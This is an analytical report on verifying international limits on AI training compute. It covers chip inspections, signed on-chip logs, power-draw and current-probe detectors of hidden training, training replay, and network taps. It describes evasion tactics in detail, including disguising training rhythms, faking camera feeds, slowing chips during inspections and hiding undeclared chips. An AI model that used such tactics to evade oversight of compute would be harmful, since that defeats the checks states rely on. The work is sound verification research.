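The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every false unit they check. If their test detects only half of the false units, they need 600 checks instead of 300. No number of checks is enough if the test can't tell false units from real ones.

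Random sampling also assumes that inspectors have access to every unit. A host that closed one hall for military reasons could put all its false chips there, even if the hall held only 2 percent of the total. The choice of units must be random, and the host must have no time to react to it. Once inspectors are in the aisle, each side could write down a secret number, and the sum would determine which rack to open.

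Inspectors can easily overlook whether their checks are independent. Many servers hold eight accelerators, so inspectors could open 38 servers and report 304 checks. But if the host had replaced whole servers, these would amount to only 38 independent checks, and if 1 percent of the servers were false, inspectors would have a 32 percent chance of finding one. The same problem arises with whole sites. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If China declared 60 AI data centers and put all its false chips in one of them, inspectors who visited 18 different sites would have a 30 percent chance of visiting that one.

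Inspectors also need two samples. They can detect missing chips, perhaps moved to a secret site, by picking serial numbers from the host's list and looking for those chips. But a more obvious way to break a cap is to keep chips that were never listed, which this check can't detect. To find those, inspectors have to pick rack positions at random and check that any chips there are on the list.

### Confirming the model and speed

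The quickest way to identify a chip is to read its markings and compare them with the serial number it reports electronically. Because stickers come off and a host can alter software, inspectors would also run and time a test workload. At peak speed, an H100 needs about 9 milliseconds to multiply two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices of 16-bit numbers, while an H20 needs about 60 milliseconds.

This test establishes only a minimum speed for a chip. A host subject to a cap on computing capacity would want its chips to look slow, and could write software that slows them down during inspections. Inspectors could bring a reference chip from a source they trust and compare its memory, power draw and X-ray images with those of the host's chips. But an X-ray won't show which cores work, which matters because an H20 is essentially an H100 with many of its cores switched off.

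More conclusive tests are slow. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), methods such as removing a chip's package require specialized laboratories and skilled analysts, so organizations usually reserve them for small samples or suspicious parts. An inspection team might run the quick test on 300 chips and send 20 to a laboratory. Those 20 checks have an 88 percent chance of exposing at least one clever fake if such fakes make up 10 percent of the chips, but only an 18 percent chance if they make up 1 percent.

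Unfamiliar domestic chips make inspection harder. Inspectors can buy Nvidia chips in many countries, and engineers outside China know them well. For a new Huawei chip, the best reference might have to come from the host, which could supply a slower version. Choosing reference chips at random from the racks would prevent this, but it wouldn't reveal a fast mode that was built into every chip of that model and left out of the published specifications.

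Nobody can currently rule out such a mode by looking at the silicon, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors to check. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design files as an open research problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an instrument for nuclear inspections built from about 500 simple parts, partly because inspectors can't confirm that a digital chip with millions of transistors has no undeclared logic.

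A host could hide only so much of a chip's speed, because no secret mode can exceed what the silicon, memory and power supply allow. Negotiators could therefore treat an unfamiliar chip as if it were as fast as the fastest known chip with the same die area and manufacturing process. SALT II had a similar rule, which counted each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had been tested with. China would probably object that counting chips this way exaggerated Huawei's capacity.

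### Keeping the count valid between visits

A count starts to go out of date once the inspectors leave. The IAEA slows this down with seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the footage shows nobody touched the container, the last count is still valid. Baker reports that the agency checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) cites more than 1,400 IAEA cameras and 400 other sensors as a precedent for continuous monitoring of data centers.

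Seals work better on spare chips in storage than on chips in use, because technicians have to open servers for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would replace nearly one every working day. Technicians could break the seals on camera and keep each failed chip for the inspectors' next visit.

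Repairs also produce innocent mismatches. If a site's records were three months out of date, about 0.11 percent of the serial numbers would be wrong, and 300 checks would have a 29 percent chance of finding at least one. A treaty would need to specify how many mismatches justify a wider search, or inspectors would accuse honest hosts fairly often.

A newer weakness of cameras is that AI can generate a convincing fake video feed in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that cryptographically prove their identity and placing each in view of at least one other. They also describe a nuclear verification system that adds laser scanners, so a cheater would have to fool several kinds of sensor at once.

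They also propose that owners send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would be cheaper than a visit and might work well against smuggling. But under a treaty, it would show only that a chip was within a day or two's journey of the embassy, not that it had been in its declared rack.

### Challenge inspections, perimeters and secrets

Even an accurate count covers only declared sites. When someone suspects there are chips at an undeclared site, the usual remedy is a challenge inspection. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have signed with the IAEA, lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice, with some qualifications.

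The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors broader formal rights. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. But the host can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which would be long enough to remove many servers. To guard against removal of evidence, the convention lets inspectors watch the exits and search departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars. Someone could therefore carry out an accelerator in a backpack, but removing 10,000 that way would be conspicuous, and the host would still have to explain the empty racks and cooling equipment.

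The larger problem is that states may not use their right to demand an inspection. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because accusing another state and finding nothing is politically damaging. The IAEA has a similar power that it rarely uses. The agency did not use this power in Syria, even after Israel bombed a building there that it later judged very likely to have been a reactor.

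Permanently monitoring a site's perimeter could stop a host from moving chips in or out between visits. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at three missile factories, with 30 monitors living near each one. At that rate, monitoring 100 data centers would take 3,000 people. Baker reports that New START dropped the practice because it was expensive and not very useful.

Hosts would worry that inspectors walking through an AI data center could see how its owner connects and cools the chips, and perhaps which customers or military units use them. Under managed access, the host can limit what inspectors see as long as they can still check what the treaty requires. In New START inspections, soft covers over the front of a missile let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. A data center operator could similarly remove the storage drives, clear the chips' memory and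 run the test workload from a disk that both sides had examined.

These precautions seem to have worked fairly well for nuclear secrets. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of the agency's inspection data since 1970, although the agency was assessing its own record.

### What earlier inspections achieved

The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and its verification budget for 2022 was roughly $150 million. A full inventory of one large nuclear facility can take ten inspectors up to two weeks. American and Soviet or Russian inspectors worked on a much smaller scale. Three treaties set annual quotas of 10 to 28 routine inspections, and 328 inspections took place under New START in total. Chemical inspectors visited about 240 industrial plants a year before the pandemic.

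Nuclear inspections have a very good record at declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard agreements. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities elsewhere while under those agreements, and the inspections did not reveal them. This could mean that inspections deter cheating at declared sites, or that they only move it elsewhere. AI inspections would probably have the same effect.

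The Additional Protocol was a response to Iraq. Baker knows of no major failure under it, but it has had little testing, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying it. The IAEA also depends heavily on outside intelligence. It has investigated secret nuclear sites in four states, and in three of them it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies.

Baker thinks inspecting AI data centers would take about as much work as the IAEA's nuclear inspections. In 2023 he found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide. Even if there were 1,000, the IAEA's number of inspections would allow about three visits a year to each. But AI inspectors would lack an important tool, because chips leave no trace in a room once they are removed, whereas nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles long after someone has removed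 the material.

### Could inspections start now?

According to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of Scher and Thiergart's study of verification, inspectors could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras "almost immediately with current technology". MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It cites an earlier judgment that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which includes destructive tests and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

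Specialists in arms control tend to worry less about the equipment than about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The 300 checks in the formula involve a similar choice, because mathematics can't determine whether 1 percent falsification and 95 percent confidence are the right standards.

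Daley mainly argues that the problems of verification make each other worse. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets. Limiting their access leaves more doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer more from what they see. The argument fits unfamiliar Chinese chips well, because an inspector who doubts a chip's declared speed will want X-rays and teardowns, which would reveal how Huawei and its factories make it. The argument is weaker for a simple count of Nvidia servers, which reveals much less than the monitoring of training runs that Daley mainly has in mind.

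In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) also argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. They object that writers on AI conflate two models of verification. In the first, the IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, and in the second, rivals check each other's compliance with negotiated limits under arms control treaties. The distinction matters for chips because the IAEA conducts its thousands of inspections mostly in states that have given up nuclear weapons. Chip inspections between the United States and China would be closer to the second model, in which quotas for routine inspections never exceeded 28 a year.

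Trained inspectors could probably count familiar chips at a cooperative site today, as the optimists claim, and Daley, Panda and McKeon don't really dispute this. They doubt that rivals would grant enough access or agree on how much uncertainty to accept. But Panda and McKeon warn against planning for the worst case, and they want technical work to begin even if an agreement looks unlikely. In one useful trial, a host would plant a few hundred fake chips in an ordinary commercial data center and see how many a foreign team could find.

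## Counters and signed logs inside the chips

Inspectors can count a site's chips to estimate how much training its owner could do, but not how much it has done. The chips themselves hold better evidence of past training, because modern accelerators constantly measure their own activity so that operators can tell whether expensive hardware is idle or overheating. If a rival could trust those measurements, it could use them to check a cap on training FLOP directly.

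### What the counters measure

Nvidia's *Profiling*, the manual for part of the company's monitoring software, lists the main counters. They measure the share of time each kind of arithmetic unit was active, the share of time data was moving to or from the chip's memory, and the amount of data the chip exchanged with other chips. The software normally reads them once a second. Other sensors record power, temperature and clock speed (cycles per second).

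The most useful counter for AI covers the tensor cores, which multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in training. An analyst could estimate one chip's work as:

FLOP = tensor activity × operations per cycle at full activity × clock speed × time

An example in the manual shows why clock speed matters. A test program kept the tensor cores of an A100, a chip from 2020, active about 93 percent of the time. The A100's rated peak with 16-bit numbers is 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so an analyst who ignored clock speed might expect 290 × 10^12. The program reached about 253 × 10^12, which makes that estimate 15 percent too high. The chip was probably running below its top clock speed, as chips often do under heavy load to stay within their power limit.

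Precision can cause a bigger error, because the tensor counter shows how busy the units are but not how many bits each number has. On an H100, the same reading could mean twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The counters also include repeated work. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and after a crash they repeat everything since the last saved copy of the model. A treaty would have to specify whether repeated work counts. Counting all of it would be easier to check, but would give a higher total than an estimate from the model's size and training data.

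An analyst also cannot tell from a counter reading which program produced it. A cluster that performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a month may have trained one model past a limit of 10^25 FLOP, trained four smaller models, or served customers. Memory traffic can help distinguish training from serving customers, since generating text usually moves more data per calculation than training does, but Nvidia warns against drawing such conclusions from one counter.

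### Turning a reading into evidence

A raw reading would be weak evidence under a treaty because the chip's owner controls the software that collects it. An administrator can pause the collection, which leaves gaps in the record. The pause can be innocent, because some of Nvidia's tools for programmers need the same counters. The owner could also edit the numbers before handing them over.

Baker and colleagues describe the features that would make the readings trustworthy, starting with secure boot, which lets a chip run only system software that an approved party has signed. That party is usually the manufacturer, though a treaty might transfer the role to a verifier. The approved software could then record the counters without letting the owner pause the recording.

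The chip also needs to sign each log with a private key, a secret number that the owner can't read or replace. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the log came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. This kind of signed statement is called an attestation.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the owner has handed over every log. A missing log leaves a gap if the chip numbers and timestamps its logs and the owner can't reset the clock. Inspectors would also have to examine randomly chosen chips for tampering, unless the chips were tamper-proof. If inspectors can recognize tampering, they need the same number of checks as when they count chips.

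Besides counter readings, the logs could include certificates proposed by Baker and colleagues, which identify the code and data that produced a model. These certificates would reveal the precision and link the arithmetic to a particular training run. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. An owner might still disguise a model or its data, and detecting this is an unsolved problem.

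Owners would not want a rival to read such detailed logs. Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that keeps data encrypted except inside an agreed program, could limit what the rival learns. Both sides would inspect the program beforehand, and it would output only an answer such as "below 10^25 FLOP". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential safety tests.

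Nvidia already offers part of this chain in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. Its software collects serial numbers, internet addresses, clock speeds and memory use, according to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*. In a check called attestation, chips sign measurements of their configuration, and Nvidia's servers compare these with the expected values, daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not how much arithmetic the chip has done. Owners choose whether to install the software, and attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on H100s or H200s.

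### Why the chips may not be secure enough

Baker and colleagues compare six approaches to verification and conclude that features inside the chips offer the most transparency. Sensors outside the chips give indirect evidence, which leaves more room for error and evasion. But they find that security is an especially severe problem for on-chip features. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the hardware protections of leading companies. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips will be robust, though they allow that the existing features might be good enough.

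This is difficult partly because the same chip does the AI work and reports on it. Stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. The owner also keeps the chip in its own building and can attack it for years. If someone finds a flaw in the silicon, the manufacturer usually can't fix it remotely.

Replacing flawed chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world's stock is now much larger, perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents. Replacing all of it with B200s at an assumed $40,000 each would cost almost $800 billion.

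### A separate processor to watch the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a second chip, the guarantee processor, do the reporting instead of the AI chip. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything else, where it could read all the data and instructions going in and out. Both chips and their memory would be inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tried to open it, a separate circuit would wipe the private key and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

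Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above that limit on a given group of chips.

This answers much of the objection about speed and security, because engineers could keep the guarantee processor simple and its design unchanged while accelerators changed every year. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, with a supply chain that all parties can monitor, so in principle the same device could be used to monitor both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

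This hardware would still be hard to build. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, calls for a processor that is fast enough to do its calculations, resists attacks that get through the enclosure, and has a reliable clock. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. The enclosure would have to withstand a determined government. It would also complicate maintenance, because opening it for repairs would trigger the wipe.

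The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as check them. For instance, it could block the accelerator unless the owner installed an update every three months. A group of states could control the rules. Petrie and colleagues make this optional, which is probably wise, since few governments would want their military or hospital computers to depend on a rival's vote.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

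A private key can also help show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

Maximum distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks cause delays too. The method is also too coarse for short distances. Shenzhen is about 30 kilometres from Hong Kong, and light makes the round trip in 0.2 milliseconds, a difference that ordinary network delays could easily hide. GPS would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to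 get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake.

Avellar and Grunewald note that the method reveals little about chips during shipping and storage, because a chip can't respond unless it is switched on and connected. It would not have tracked the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

Cost estimates for location verification have become less optimistic. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank that favors the idea, put the cost at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET concluded in September 2026 that location verification was affordable but would have a "non-trivial cost". It would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. Of the methods it compared, CSET prefers signal delay backed by physical inspections, with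 a certified third party running the servers. It expects signal delay to be cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows.

Under a treaty, this method could cheaply confirm that declared chips were still in roughly the right region. It would not find unregistered chips or measure how owners use their chips.

### American legislation and Chinese suspicion

If enacted, the US Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of verifying where exported chips are. The options in the bill's March 2026 text include signal-delay checks and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them.

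A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 that month, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December.

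The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

The act would do little to verify a treaty between the United States and China. It applies to exports, so it would not cover chips in American data centers or Huawei chips in Chinese ones. It would cover the Nvidia chips that China still buys legally, but the Chinese government is already suspicious of those. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions.

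Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, replies in *The Chip Security Act*, its defense of the bill, that the text doesn't require kill switches or geofencing. That is unlikely to reassure Beijing, because a chip could still contain features the law doesn't require. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China condemned the bill and two related ones in July.

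### Two rival hardware stacks

China's move to domestic chips creates a problem of trust on both sides. Huawei has also implemented or announced a version of Confidential Computing, so its chips may eventually produce signed logs. But a signature proves only that someone with the right key signed the log. If Huawei kept copies of the keys, the Chinese government could order it to forge logs for chips that appeared to be working normally. Inspectors would find no tampering, because the chips would be exactly as Huawei had made them. China would have the same worry about Nvidia, which uses its own servers to check its chips.

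Replacing the chips would help only if both sides trusted the new ones, and it would be slow. Huawei is estimated to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, so replacing a million older chips would take eight months of its production. An agreement could instead require the features only in new chips. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up 9 percent of it in two years. But they would still amount to 50 million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in 14 hours at 40 percent utilization. Inspectors would have to keep counting these older chips until their owners scrapped them.

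A joint design review would require Nvidia and Huawei to show rival engineers how their chips work. The review could cover only the security circuits, ideally an open design that both companies adopted, but an engineer could hide a way around those circuits elsewhere on the chip. Checking that a finished chip matches its design files is also an unsolved problem.

External devices do not require trust in either company's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design, perhaps developed jointly. The devices would need seals and random checks, as an electricity meter would. The host would also restrict how much data they could send out, and the verifier would need a supply chain it trusted. These requirements are also demanding, but the devices would contain far less circuitry to check than an accelerator, and owners could attach some versions to the chips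 they already have.

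## Verifying training FLOP from outside the chips

A verifier who can't trust the counters and logs inside the chips has to estimate training FLOP in some other way. One standard formula needs only the model's size and the amount of training data:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This estimate fits dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so analysts count only those.

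The other, based on the hardware, is the familiar product of chips, peak speed, utilization and time. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent, and with the H100's more exact 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the hardware formula gives:

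(3.084 × 10^7 hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is about 16 percent higher, probably because some of the chip time went to restarts and later stages of training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models allow either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. But both calculations depend on numbers from Meta, which a rival government would want to check.

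### What a power reading can rule out

Satellite images and customs records show how much computing a site or country could do. A chip that spent a month training a forbidden model has the same import record as one that spent the month answering customers' questions, so from outside an analyst can calculate only an upper limit on training FLOP.

Suppose a meter shows that the computers at a site drew 10 MW for 30 days. If they are B200s, at 2.06 kW each, there are about 4,900 of them, equal to 12,400 H100s. At 16-bit precision and full speed, they could perform:

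12,400 × 10^15 × (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

With 8-bit numbers, the ceiling doubles to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A more realistic total, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The meter reading would be the same if the site had done no training.

Final training runs usually use a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $2 billion went to serving users and most of the rest to research and experiments. If the final training run used a tenth of the compute at the 10 MW site, it would take about 10^24 FLOP. But a company can reserve one site entirely for training, so a company-wide average can't rule out a larger run at any particular site.

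A developer could declare its permitted work and let the verifier check whether the electricity use matches. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how much extra work such a check could miss. On Nvidia's A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with precision but also with the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros, for example, uses less energy because fewer transistors switch. A cheater can therefore save energy on the declared work and use it for undeclared work.

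In one experiment, a cheating run used as much energy as an honest one while performing hidden operations equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. The hidden work was a block of 8-bit arithmetic, not a real training run. The calculated worst case was 116 percent, which can exceed 100 percent because hidden 8-bit work can run faster than the declared 16-bit work. Kimpson and colleagues could lower this to 5.9 percent, but only by assuming that the verifier knew the chip's clock speed, could re-run the declared work, and had to consider only two kinds of hidden AI calculation. They know of no deployable way to check the clock speed independently.

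### Recognizing training by its rhythm

The timing of power use can reveal more than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, which takes less power, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. A site serving customers handles a changing mix of requests, so its power use normally has no steady rhythm.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that splits five minutes of power readings into short overlapping frames and looks for a rhythm that persists from frame to frame, even if its speed changes slowly. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods. That would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, but combining a day's readings cut the rate to roughly one in a thousand days. The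 meter must take at least two readings a second. The quarter-hourly meters common at industrial sites would average about 900 cycles into each reading, which would hide the rhythm.

Most attempts to hide the rhythm failed or greatly slowed training. The best one, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87 percent of these runs within a day. In a small real training run, this method also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 percent.

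These detection rates come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of ordinary serving themselves without checking it against measurements. Some permitted work also has a regular rhythm and would set off the detector. A developer could also install batteries that smooth the load before it reaches the meter. Grid operators may want such batteries anyway, so their presence would be weak evidence of concealment. The verifier could respond by putting a meter between the batteries and the chips.

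Sensors closer to the chips have worked well in tests on real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

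They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest to detect mixed a lot of serving with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes small updates to a few added parameters. A classifier trained on the other disguises caught this one only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports similar accuracy using the chip's own sensors, about 98 percent on average and 43 percent for the hardest disguise. But the owner could falsify those readings.

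A verifier can instead record the permitted work and flag anything different, so it doesn't have to predict every disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that a monitor of this kind caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving on one H200, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the results.

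The monitor's weak point is the recording session used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson included a minute and a half of training in the half hour of recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still detected ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem.

These detectors don't measure FLOP, but if one showed that a site had trained for only 10 of 30 days, the verifier could cut its upper bound on the site's training FLOP by two thirds.

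### Re-running parts of the training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a four-step method for checking the training itself through records that the developer keeps.

1. At random moments, each chip calculates a hash of the part of the model in its memory. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, but doesn't reveal the data.
2. The developer saves the training data, the settings and regular copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints.
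3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the matching training records.
4. The verifier re-runs some stretches between checkpoints and compares the results.

Once the records pass, the verifier can use them to calculate training FLOP. But the first step again requires accurate logs from the chips, and inspectors have to look for tampering.

The number of chips to inspect rises with the total number of chips and falls with the size of the forbidden run. Shavit calculates that for a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month, inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year out of 100,000 H100s, or 77,200 out of 10 million. With today's world total of perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents, they would need to check nearly 400,000. Lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP would raise that to almost 4 million. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips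 a year, as Shavit assumes, this would take about 4,000 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The calculation also covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a hash from before a run crosses the limit can't show a violation.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so researchers have looked for checks that take less. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that a model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, and that this effect then fades. A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on. In experiments on small models such as GPT-2, checks like this added as little as 1.3 percent to the compute of the original run. But the verifier had to see the model and its data, and Choi and colleagues don't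 claim that the method withstands every attack.

In more recent schemes, the verifier re-runs randomly chosen stretches of training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes hashes of its checkpoints before anyone knows which stretches will be chosen. Different chips give slightly different results, so the verifier compares the size of any mismatch with how much the model changed during that stretch. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for counting chips.

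*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested verification by replay on a LoRA run with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training took about six minutes. The verifier spent almost two and a half minutes replaying 34 steps and stopped at the eighth of ten randomly chosen points. These times are a poor guide to how long it would take to check a run that lasts for months, and nobody appears to have published a test on a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

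#### The chip time left over

Even a perfect record covers only the training the developer declared. To limit hidden training, the verifier also has to account for the rest of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart describe this as showing that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to carry out a violation.

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours could provide about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, half the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. In a country with 2 million H100-equivalents, the unaccounted-for 5 percent could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

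A developer can also free up chip time by understating its utilization. If its software achieves 45 percent utilization but it claims 35 percent, 22 percent of the declared time is free for other work. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best achievable utilization as an open problem. For the re-runs, the verifier also needs computers that both sides trust not to leak the model, and somebody would have to build them.

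### Network taps and speed limits

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a system in which taps record what goes in and out of the computers, but the verifier receives only hashes of that data. The verifier later picks random samples, and the developer must supply the original data for them to a sealed facility, where computers repeat the work and report only whether the results match. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

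Taps on the cables that leave a data center should add less than 0.01 percent to the site's upfront cost, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. But chips exchange most of their training data inside the building, where traffic is much heavier and taps are harder to install. Taps at the boundary make it harder to get the results of hidden work out, but they don't directly prevent the work, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) acknowledges.

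The verifier has to check what the outgoing data is, as well as how much of it there is. A 16-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which someone could send out over 30 days at about 0.3 megabytes per second, a rate that would be easy to miss in a busy site's traffic. The engineering company Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes a pilot it is building that combines taps and re-running on a rack of H200s.

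A simpler approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Separate copies of a model can serve customers without communicating, but in ordinary training they must exchange large updates at every step. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured this traffic between two machines with two A100s each. Training used 1 to 3 gigabytes per second, while serving text used about 10 kilobytes per second. The paper suggests a limit of 1 megabyte per second. Image generation peaked at 0.7 megabytes per second, close to the limit, and loading a model exceeded it, so a treaty would need an exception for loading.

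The limit doesn't affect training within a group. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s with fast connections to each other would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. The prototype is also easy to bypass because it runs on the owner's machines. A real system would need limiters that the owner couldn't alter, and inspectors would have to look for extra cables.

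### What counts as one run

All of these methods depend on the parties agreeing on what counts as a training run, which is becoming harder as developers spread training over more places, stages and models.

#### Many sites

In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the exchanges, which reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second. Under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending one copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days. But they warn that better methods might eventually work within that limit.

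Without a speed limit, the total FLOP of a distributed training run is hard to calculate. Power meters at 20 sites might show that all of them were training, but not whether they were training 20 models or one. Shavit suggests treating all the chips in a country, or even the world, as if they had one owner, which would greatly increase the number of inspections.

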